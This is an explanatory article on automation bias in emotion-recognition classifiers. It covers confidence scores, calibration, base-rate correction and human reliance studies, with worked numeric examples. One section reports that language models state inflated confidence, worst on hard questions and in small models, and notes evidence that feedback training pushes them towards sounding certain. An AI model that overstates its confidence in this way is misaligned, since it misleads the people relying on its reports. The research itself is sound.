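# Automation bias and user understanding of classifier confidence as a safeguard

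## What the safeguard asks of operators, and why it was proposed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of one's own checking and judgement. It first drew attention in aviation and healthcare, and it now matters wherever software classifies people by what they feel, who they are or whether they cheated. One proposed safeguard is to train the people who see the outputs, without changing the software. An employer, clinic or exam board teaches them to read each output as a probability and to defer to what the person being classified says.

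In a video job interview, for example, software might analyse the candidate's face and show the interviewer "angry, 82%". He asks whether something is wrong, and she answers that she is concentrating. The software is a classifier, a system that assigns an input such as a face, a voice or a text to one of several categories. The 82% is its confidence score, which indicates how likely the output is to be right. The interviewer is the operator, the person who sees the output and decides what to do about the person classified, in this case the candidate. Her answer is a self-report, a person's statement about their own state, identity or conduct. Sometimes the operator is also the person classified, as when someone checks the results from their own stress tracker.

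The safeguard has two instructions for the interviewer. The first is to read the classifier's output as a probability. A score of 82% leaves nearly one chance in five that the label is wrong, and even that estimate holds only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match outcomes. The second is to accept the candidate's self-report over the label and continue the interview on the assumption that the candidate is concentrating.

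These instructions can conflict. An interviewer who followed only the first might weigh the 82% against the candidate's answer and conclude that she is probably angry and too polite to admit it. The instruction to give way requires him to accept her answer whatever the score. The score then affects his conduct only when he does not ask, when she does not answer, or when her answer agrees with the screen. Uncertainty about the output cannot by itself justify that much deference, because self-reports are uncertain too.

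### The 2021 guidelines

*Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, a 2021 paper by Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, proposes twelve guidelines. Both instructions derive from these, though neither appears there word for word. Seven of the paper's nine authors worked at Microsoft. Another, Rosalind Picard of MIT, wrote the 1997 book that gave the field of affective computing its name.

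They worried about a change in who used the technology. Domain experts had once run emotion recognition in small laboratory studies with costly sensors, but by 2021 anyone could buy it as an online service, often without knowing its limits. They found companies selling it for screening job candidates, monitoring employees, proctoring exams, detecting lies and flagging depression. The harms they foresaw included lost job opportunities and interference with private life. They also blamed the way people described the products. A careful researcher would say that such a system matches patterns to the labels that human observers in a particular training context would probably choose, but by the time this description reached the public, it had become "reading inner feelings".

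The paper's leading example is a pair of photographs of the tennis player Serena Williams. An algorithm given only her face, with its stretched mouth and wrinkled nose, would probably label it "anger". Given the wider picture, in which she pumps her fist after a win, it would probably choose "excitement". The second label may be closer, but Hernandez and colleagues point out that someone would have to ask her to establish how she felt in either case.

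Guideline G1 turns this into a rule. Those who build and use emotion recognition should avoid value judgements about others and should not treat its predictions as ground truth, the correct answer against which a prediction is checked. The instruction to read outputs as probabilities applies G1 to the interviewer. The instruction to defer to the candidate's own account draws on the remark about asking Williams, but goes further than the paper does. The paper immediately adds that her answer could be distorted by the wording of the question, faulty memory, or a mistake about what had caused her excitement. It also lists alexithymia (difficulty in identifying one's own feelings) and unequal power between the parties as reasons a self-report can mislead, and unequal power is inherent in a job interview. The guidelines therefore support asking the candidate but do not establish that her answer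 should always prevail.

Researchers disagree about what would count as the truth about the candidate's anger. Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue against accepting computer scientists' models of emotion as ground truth, because the models rest on rival theories. Most commercial systems follow a tradition that treats emotions as drives with bodily signs that people find hard to hide from a trained observer. Another tradition holds that an emotion is essentially a felt experience. On the first theory, the candidate's expression could be credible evidence against what she says she feels. On the second, she is the one having the experience, and the camera provides only indirect evidence of it.

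For decisions with serious consequences, Hernandez and colleagues recommend that predictions go to an expert operator such as a clinician, an interviewer or a proctor. The organisation should give this person the time, support and awareness of the situation to reconcile unexpected behaviour with the limits of the technology, and the operator should be prepared to take personal responsibility for the outcome. Even a well-trained interviewer does not meet these conditions if he has only a few minutes per candidate, no one to consult and no personal stake in a wrong rejection.

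The authors then warn that automation bias may influence even these experts, but propose no remedy. They also leave it to later research to determine which ways of conveying the complexity of emotions work. The guidelines are therefore a reasoned proposal, without evidence that trained operators behave differently.

### Who answers for the output

Training the interviewer would be an odd place to put all the responsibility, since he did not build the classifier and probably did not choose it. Ong (2021), in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, divides the duties. Developers must show that the system is scientifically valid, that they have minimised its biases, and that it works on people outside the training data. The organisation that deploys it answers for the purpose, the data and the decisions, a responsibility that Ong calls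 ethical now and expects to become legal. (Ong uses "operator" for that organisation; here the word means the person at the screen.)

The deploying organisation must train its staff to use the system, interpret the output correctly and deal with errors. Ong describes the outputs as "noisy inferences" from an incomplete statistical model, which is very close to the instruction to read them as probabilities. The framework has no equivalent rule for cases where the output conflicts with what the person says.

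Ong also argues that before training interviewers, an employer should demand proof that the predictions hold for its own applicants. If the developer lacks the data to test this, the employer should supply it, for instance when the model was trained mostly on white European or American faces and the employer recruits in Asia. Without that proof, interviewers would be learning to interpret a score such as "82%" when nobody has established what it means for their applicants.

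People can also misuse a system that was installed for a good purpose. In one of Ong's examples, a school installs software that detects engagement in order to improve its teaching, and individual teachers start to penalise pupils who score low, some of whom may have attention deficits or trouble at home. Those teachers might fully understand that the scores are uncertain. Hiring adds a conflict of interest, because candidates may feel that the employer will use their emotional data against them. Ong leaves open how to weigh the candidate's risk against the employer's benefit. Candidates also have a motive to deny anger that they do feel, which is a problem for a rule that defers to their own account of their feelings.

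### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the usual formal definition of automation bias, in which Mosier and colleagues describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier and colleagues distinguish two resulting errors. A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong, as when an interviewer marks a candidate down as hostile because the screen shows "angry". An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a candidate is close to tears but the interviewer carries on because the screen shows "neutral".

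Medical studies have measured both omission and commission errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with the help of software alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants made omission errors, missing 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants who had no software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of commission errors with automated heart tracings. Clinicians accepted wrong readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

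Complacency is a related failing. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds three elements in the varying definitions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. For the interviewer, this would mean comparing the screen with the candidates' behaviour all morning but stopping by late afternoon. The standard is how much checking the system's known error rate warrants, so an employer who has never measured that rate cannot set one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* links complacency in clinicians to multitasking, the end of a shift and systems that have usually been reliable.

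In practice, automation bias and complacency overlap. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats them as joint causes of automation misuse, with lack of attention central to both. The difference still matters for training, because a course might address an interviewer's complacency by persuading him to look at the candidate more often, yet he might still accept the classifier's label after looking.

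### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

If an interviewer is told to distrust the classifier and rejects all its outputs, he will also reject the correct ones. Researchers therefore count both over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed counting them by recording the operator's first judgement, the advice, and the final decision in each case.

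The first judgement matters because a person's agreement with the software is weak evidence that the software influenced them. If the interviewer thought "angry" before he looked at the screen, the software may have had no effect on his final answer of "angry". Schemmer and colleagues consider it ethically important whether a person abandoned a correct view because of a system's advice or would have been wrong without it. They therefore exclude every case in which the first judgement already matches the advice.

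Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists them under several counting schemes. The table compares the older scheme, which ignores the first judgement, with that of Schemmer and colleagues.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Count without the first judgement | Count with the first judgement |
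|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
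| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

The four remaining cases yield two ratios. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that the operator keeps when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that the operator changes to follow the advice when it is correct. Both equal 1 for an ideal operator.

The choice of scheme can change the result substantially. Suppose an interviewer labels 100 recordings "angry" or "not angry", first alone and then with the classifier's advice, which is wrong on 30 of them. His first judgement was right on 20 of those 30, and he abandons it in 8. He was wrong on the other 10 and stays wrong. If the scheme takes his first judgement into account, over-reliance is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 0.6. If it doesn't, over-reliance is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Now suppose that on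 the 70 recordings with correct advice, he was wrong at first on 25, kept his wrong answer on 5 of those, and changed none of his correct judgements. Under-reliance is then 5 out of 25, or 20%, in the first scheme and 5 out of 70, or 7%, in the second. The same behaviour could therefore make a training course look better or worse depending on which scheme its evaluators chose, and the field has not settled on one. Among the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach and ten the newer one.

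In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants failed to correct wrong AI advice in about three in five cases. They overrode it in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These counts are hard to apply to the interview. They require someone to record a first judgement before the screen shows anything, which is impossible when the display runs throughout a live conversation. Even a recorded first judgement may not stay independent of the system for long. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to sort fictitious patients into three diseases before and after advice, and noticed that repeated contact with the system could shift the estimates people gave before seeing the next piece of advice. Also, 20 of the 22 studies in the review used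 novices rather than professionals.

The hardest problem is specific to emotions. Every row of the table needs a known right answer, but for the candidate who says she is concentrating, there may be none apart from her own account. An evaluator who treats self-reports as the right answer assumes that they are better evidence than the classifier, and using observers' labels instead means assuming that the observers know better than the candidate.

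### Five conditions for the training to reduce harm

The argument that a training course will lead to fewer wrongly rejected candidates depends on five conditions, all of which must hold.

1. The score is informative. If candidates whom the classifier scores "angry, 82%" are angry no more often than the rest, careful reading of the number gains nothing.
2. The operator understands the score, including what it leaves out.
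3. Understanding changes decisions. An interviewer may explain the 82% correctly in a test and still mark the candidate down an hour later.
4. The self-report is better evidence than the output. Where people have strong reasons to conceal something, or cannot tell what they feel, giving way to them may exchange one error for another.
5. The effect survives ordinary work: a full day of interviews, a manager who wants quick decisions, and the months after the course has ended.

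## What a classifier's score means

The 82% on the interviewer's screen starts out as a raw number. For each category on its list, the neural network inside the classifier computes a logit, a value of any size, positive or negative. The better the face matches what the network learned about a category, the higher the logit. Most classifiers convert logits to percentages with a function called softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

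pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for one category and pᵢ is that category's share of the total. Suppose the software has three categories, and the candidate's face produces logits of 3.0 for angry, 1.2 for neutral and 0.1 for happy. The exponentials are 20.1, 3.3 and 1.1, which sum to 24.5. Dividing each by that sum gives 82%, 13.5% and 4.5%. The screen shows the largest share with its label.

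These shares are positive and add up to 100%, as probabilities must, but softmax would produce such shares from any three numbers. Doubling the logits would keep the order the same but change the display to "angry, 97%". The formula does not compare the figure with how often such faces turn out to be angry. Softmax also divides the whole 100% among the listed categories. Concentration is not listed here, so a candidate who is concentrating is still scored as some mixture of angry, neutral and happy.

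### Calibration and its error measure

Whether a score of 82% means anything as a probability depends on the classifier's calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, which is that for every score p, a proportion p of the predictions with that score should be correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions scored 0.8 should be correct.

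"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) found that most image and text classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated and tended to be overconfident, although a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on two-category tasks. The overconfidence arises partly because the training penalty keeps falling as a network puts more probability on the right label, even after it classifies nearly every training example correctly. A large network can therefore keep reducing the penalty by becoming more certain. In one network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a phase of training when its probabilities were getting worse.

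The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator takes a set of cases with known labels, sorts the outputs into bands by score, and compares the average score in each band with the share of correct outputs. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − mean scoreₘ|

where nₘ is the number of outputs in band m and n is the total. The table works this through for 200 invented outputs.

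| Band | Outputs | Mean score | Share correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 50 | 52% | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 60–80% | 50 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 90% | 75% | 15 | 7.5 |
| All | 200 | 75.5% | 65% | | ECE = 10.5 |

An ECE of 10.5 points understates the problem for an interviewer who reacts only to high scores, because the gap in the top band is 15 points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe an alternative, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band. The ECE also depends on where the evaluator draws the bands, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out within the same band.

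Pooling the labels can also hide errors. Suppose a system gives "happy" and "angry" equally often, always with a score of 82%, and is right 95% of the time about happy and 69% of the time about angry. Its average accuracy is 82%, so the top scores look perfectly calibrated, but the score is inflated whenever the label is "angry". *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes calibration of the top score from calibration for each category, and an employer who cares about anger needs the calibration figure for that category.

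Vendors do not always publish the information needed to interpret a score. Phonexia's *Emotion Recognition*, the documentation for a commercial voice-analysis product, describes the output as a "probability" for each of four emotions (angry, sad, happy and neutral). In its example results, on a Czech dataset, the system's "angry" classifications were right 48% of the time, and it detected 68% of the recordings labelled angry. The documentation does not give the size of the dataset, but all of its published figures would fit a set as small as 227 recordings, 19 of them angry. It also gives no calibration figure, so a buyer could not work out from it what a score of 82% for anger means.

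### Temperature scaling

Developers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the network. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the candidate's logits become 1.5, 0.6 and 0.05, and the scores become 61% angry, 25% neutral and 14% happy. The categories keep the same order, so the label on the screen and the classifier's accuracy don't change. Developers set T using labelled examples kept out of training, choosing the value that makes the true labels most probable.

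Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence scores using a single number, on a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. It reduced the network's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 16.53% to 1.26%. The gain was smaller on a collection of newsgroup posts, where ECE fell from 8.02% to 4.11%. Across their vision tasks, temperature scaling outperformed much more complex corrections.

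However, a single temperature applies to every case. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that this lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions together, leaving some correct outputs with scores that are too low and some errors with scores that are too high. The method also assumes that the labelled examples resemble the cases the classifier will meet later. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. A temperature that a vendor fitted on studio recordings may therefore be wrong for webcam interviews. To find out, the employer would need labelled recordings of its own applicants, the same evidence Ong wants employers to demand before they train anyone.

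### Calibrated scores that distinguish nobody

A score can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose raters would call 30% of candidates angry, and the software shows "angry, 30%" for every face. The ECE is zero because the score matches the overall rate, but the interviewer learns nothing about the individual candidate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, compare this to a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day.

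The missing quality is discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, or to angry faces than to other faces. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The AUC does not measure calibration. Software that showed 99% for every angry face and 98% for every other face would have a perfect AUC of 1.0, but an interviewer who read the 98% as the probability of anger would be wrong about nearly every calm candidate. Flores and colleagues note that the AUC describes how well a score would perform if it were ideally calibrated, so it tends to overstate the performance of the score people actually see. A vendor's AUC can help an employer judge whether high scorers are worth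 a follow-up question, but the interviewer also needs to know how well the scores are calibrated before reading one as a probability.

### When the condition is rare

Even a calibrated score can mislead when an employer uses the classifier on people who differ from those in the calibration set. The most common reason is a change in the base rate. Angry faces are rare in job interviews, so a vendor that wants enough examples may assemble a set in which raters labelled half of the faces angry. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* describes the same practice in medicine, where a study might recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease and train a classifier on them.

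Suppose that the classifier gives a candidate 0.90 for anger, and that this score is correctly calibrated on the half-and-half set. In the employer's interviews, raters would call only 2% of faces angry. (These inputs are illustrative.) The correction is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

1. The score's odds are 0.90 / 0.10 = 9.
2. The old prior odds, from the calibration set, are 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.
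3. The new prior odds, from the interviews, are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204.
4. The corrected odds are 9 × (0.0204 / 1) = 0.184.
5. The corrected probability is 0.184 / 1.184, or about 15.5%.

On a balanced set, a score of 0.90 means that the score is nine times as common among angry faces as among the others. Suppose 9% of angry faces and 1% of the others get this score. If raters would call 200 of 10,000 candidates' faces angry, 18 of those 200 get the score, and so do 98 of the other 9,800. Only 18 of the 116 candidates with this score (15.5%) have faces that raters would call angry, so "angry" is no longer the most likely label for them.

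*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for the original population needs its scores corrected after the base rate changes.

The calculation assumes that only the base rate has changed. Candidates whom raters would call angry must be as likely to get any given score as the angry faces in the calibration set, and likewise for the others. This holds if the vendor drew both halves of its set from interviews like the employer's and selected them only by label. It fails if the vendor used actors for the angry half, or if its other faces were mostly relaxed people watching films. Interview candidates frown with concentration, so more of those whom raters would not call angry may get the score. If 3% of them did, instead of 1%, raters would call only 18 of the 312 candidates with that score angry, or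 less than 6%.

Another kind of change, which *Shift Happens* (2021) and other work on changing data call covariate shift, needs no correction. The mix of faces differs, but each particular face is as likely as before to have a given label. This could easily happen with ratings if an employer's applicants scowled less than the people in the vendor's recordings but raters still called any given scowl angry. A score that was accurate for each individual face would then still be accurate. The employer therefore has to know why the base rate differs before applying the formula, and the vendor's selection of examples is usually the best clue.

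The employer must also know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues offer a way to estimate it without labels. Their method starts from the base rate in the training set, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeats until it settles. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. When 10% of the new cases were positive, the method estimated 14.7%. Accuracy still rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true rate would have given. But an overestimate of that size matters more to someone reading an individual probability than to someone counting correct labels. Overconfident scores make the estimate worse, so *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* requires developers to calibrate the scores before using them for estimation.

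### From rated anger to felt anger

The 15.5% is the probability that raters would call the candidate's face angry. The interviewer wants to know whether she is angry, and raters can be wrong about that even if the classifier predicts their judgments perfectly.

Emotion datasets generally get their labels from observers, who often disagree. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (Larsen, Das and Clemmensen, 2026) examines IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted conversations in which three annotators labelled each utterance and the majority decided. All the annotators agreed on only about 20% of utterances, and nearly 25% had no clear majority. The remaining utterances, more than half, got their labels from a divided vote. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict the outcome of such votes.

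Getting from the vote to the feeling requires two further numbers. Suppose that 40% of the candidates whom raters would call angry do feel angry, and that 2% of the other candidates do. Both figures are again invented for illustration. The candidate has a 15.5% chance of belonging to the first group and an 84.5% chance of belonging to the second, so the probability that she feels angry is

0.155 × 0.40 + 0.845 × 0.02 = 0.062 + 0.017 = 0.079

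or about 8%. A display of "angry, 90%" has become a chance of roughly one in twelve that she is angry. Under the same inputs, about 2.8% of all candidates feel angry, so the score does carry some information: it nearly triples the probability. Yet no score, however high, could lift it above 40%, because that is the share of people with angry-looking faces who feel anger.

A large majority of candidates do not look angry, so the result depends heavily on how many of them are hiding anger. If 10% were, instead of 2%, the probability for this candidate would be about 15%. The average for all candidates would then be almost 11%, so the score would have changed the estimate very little.

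An employer may chain the two calculations only if three conditions hold. First, the base rate in the first calculation must be the rate at which raters would call faces angry. If the 2% were the share of candidates who feel angry, the calculation would mix two definitions of a positive case. Second, the 40% and the 2% in the second calculation must come from candidates like the employer's, because both would change where anger is more common. Third, once the raters' verdict is known, the score must give no further information about whether the candidate feels angry. If, among faces that raters call angry, those with higher scores more often belonged to people who were angry, the employer would need to measure the 40% separately for high-scoring candidates. If the vendor calibrated its scores against self-reports, the employer should leave out the second calculation.

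Researchers have measured how often classifiers agree with self-reports, but the rates for a particular employer's applicants are almost never available. A trainer can still use the arithmetic to show an interviewer how far the displayed score can be from the probability he cares about, even when every component is working as designed.

### Scores spread over several emotions

Some systems show the percentage for every label instead of only the top label. An interviewer who sees "angry 45%, neutral 42%, happy 13%" can tell that the call is close, which "angry" alone would not show. Someone can also correct the full list for base rates by multiplying each percentage by the ratio of that label's new base rate to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the original scores of 82% angry, 13.5% neutral and 4.5% happy are calibrated on a set with equal thirds. In interviews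 where raters would call 2% of faces angry, 90% neutral and 8% happy, the scores become about 12% angry, 86% neutral and 3% happy, so the most likely label changes from angry to neutral.

An output such as "60% angry, 40% sad" has at least three possible meanings. The percentages could be the probabilities that most raters would choose each label. They could be estimates of the share of raters who would choose each label. Or they could describe a person who feels both emotions, somewhat more angry than sad. Each meaning needs a different test. An evaluator can use the expected calibration error (ECE) to check the probabilities for the majority label, and can compare predicted shares of raters with actual shares. A blend of feelings has no agreed measurement to compare the output with, except perhaps the person's own description.

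Larsen and colleagues argue that a single label gives a false impression of precision. They favour outputs that preserve disagreement, including soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each label. In one of their examples, an actor says "Look. It's a nice day. Why are we arguing?" with an exaggerated smile. Separate models for the words, the voice and the face all chose "happy", but the annotators heard anger or frustration. The three models agreed on only about 4% of utterances. An interviewer might reasonably take such rare agreement as strong confirmation, and in this case it would have misled him.

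Scores are also ambiguous when the emotion changes during a recording, because Phonexia's software returns an average. A caller who is furious for half the call and calm for the rest could receive much the same percentages as one who sounds faintly irritated throughout. Because most recordings come out as neutral, the company suggests looking at the second most probable emotion to understand the underlying tone. This advice treats the percentages as amounts of each emotion in the speaker's mood. If they are instead probabilities, a second-place score of 15% for anger means that the speaker is probably not angry at all.

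### The stated confidence of language models

An employer could also give the interview transcript to a large language model and ask it whether the candidate was angry and how sure it is. The reply might be "angry, 82%". Unlike a softmax score, this figure is text that the model generates in the same way as the rest of its answer.

Language models use softmax to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can read confidence from these probabilities, but commercial providers often withhold them. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, which requires only one request. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, has the model choose one of four answers and give a number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure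 guess.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model's stated confidence cannot be trusted because the model learns how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. Some evidence fits this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that they tended to give round numbers, as people do. Across six sets of questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

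The models were overconfident mainly on hard questions. To vary difficulty while keeping everything else constant, Michael and colleagues gave the models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from official US life tables. The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by much less than the real chance did. For the one-year margin, they stated 34.2% on average when the real chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%.

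On the same task, models that developers market for reasoning did much better than ordinary chat models:

| Life-expectancy task | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation of stated confidence with the real chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence in multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

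A correlation of 0.94 is hard to explain if stated confidence only imitates human phrasing, though the models may have seen the life tables in training.

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models, including some from 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but smaller model, came last with 0.367. The Brier score is not a pure measure of calibration, because it also rewards knowing the answers.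 The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but scores worse than the best models. Models were also underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, strong models stated 25% but guessed right more often than that.

Stated confidence can also rank answers usefully on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the AUROC was 0.714, which means that when one solved problem was paired with one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher chance about 71% of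 the time.

An employer might choose a small model because it is cheap and can run on the employer's own computers. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The models in that study have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is correct, but it is almost unrelated to the signal that governs the confidence they state. Training on human feedback pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because people prefer answers that sound sure.

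All of these tests used questions with known or checkable answers, and none asked a model to judge what someone was feeling. If models are also overconfident on hard questions about emotion, a model that labels a transcript as angry will probably overstate its confidence most when human raters disagree. The interviewer is unlikely to notice this by himself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that most people working with a miscalibrated system did not notice the miscalibration.

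## How people read confidence scores, and whether practice corrects them

An interviewer with no training will probably treat a high confidence score as a reason to agree with the classifier and a low one as a reason to ignore it. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which people tended to trust advice with a score above 80% and to doubt advice with a score below 60%. This habit is reasonable as long as high scores go with right answers, but the paper's own experiment included many cases in which they did not.

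The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw an answer from a supposed AI system and could change their own. A sentence in Italian accompanied the advice and described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved about 26% alone. On 8 puzzles, the confidence matched the outcome, because the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On 7, the advice was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other 5, the system was moderately confident.

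The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the 8 puzzles where confidence matched correctness. On the 7 where it did not, accuracy rose by 2 points, which could be due to chance. To measure automation bias, Fregosi and colleagues looked at cases in which participants had the right answer and then received wrong advice. They compared how often participants gave up the right answer with how often they kept it, so a value of 1 would mean that both were equally common. The value was 0.14 where confidence matched correctness and 0.46 where it did not. They also measured conservatism bias, the opposite error, in which participants keep a wrong answer after receiving right advice. The table gives both measures by the confidence that participants saw.

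| Confidence shown | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Average rating of usefulness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Fregosi and colleagues label the 8 answers whose confidence matched their correctness "calibrated" and the other 7 "miscalibrated". They assigned these labels to single answers after the fact, but calibration is a property of a whole set of outputs. Wrong advice counts as calibrated exactly when its confidence is low, so the automation-bias figures for "calibrated" and for low confidence are the same 0.14, taken from the same answers. The study compares confidence that separates right from wrong answers perfectly with confidence that is high for wrong answers and low for right ones, which is closer to a test of discrimination. A vendor who only reduced a classifier's expected calibration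 error should not expect a gain of 20 points.

The labels matched the outcome on only 8 of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, so they were nearly useless overall, but participants still followed them. Everyone saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain part of the difference between confidence levels. Otherwise, it is hard to see why people resisted wrong advice better when the confidence was moderate than when it was low.

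People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they follow a system's recommendation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Participants knew that the system had been right about 76% of the time, yet reached only 49.8% accuracy after seeing its answers. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. An interviewer who is sure he can read faces may therefore ignore a good classifier, and one who doubts himself may follow a poor one.

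### Noticing that scores are too high or too low

Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study rated the "calibrated" advice slightly more useful, at 2.21 against 2.09, and the researchers suspect this is because participants sensed when the confidence was wrong. But the difference in ratings between high and low confidence was five times as large, and people who simply followed the label would have produced most of the same results.

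Li and colleagues tested whether people can tell when a system's confidence scores are too low or too high. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with a system's answer and confidence score. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average score was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. After ten practice photographs without being told the right answers, participants judged whether the scores were too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of the first group recognised that the scores were too low, and only 26% of the third recognised that they were too high, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options.

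In a second experiment, also with 126 people, the researchers told each group at the start whether its system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave participants the right answer after each practice photograph and the system's accuracy at the end of practice. About three quarters of participants with a miscalibrated system now described it correctly. All groups then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. The researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

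| System and support | Recognised miscalibration | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, no support | 26% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| Overconfident, with support | 74% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |
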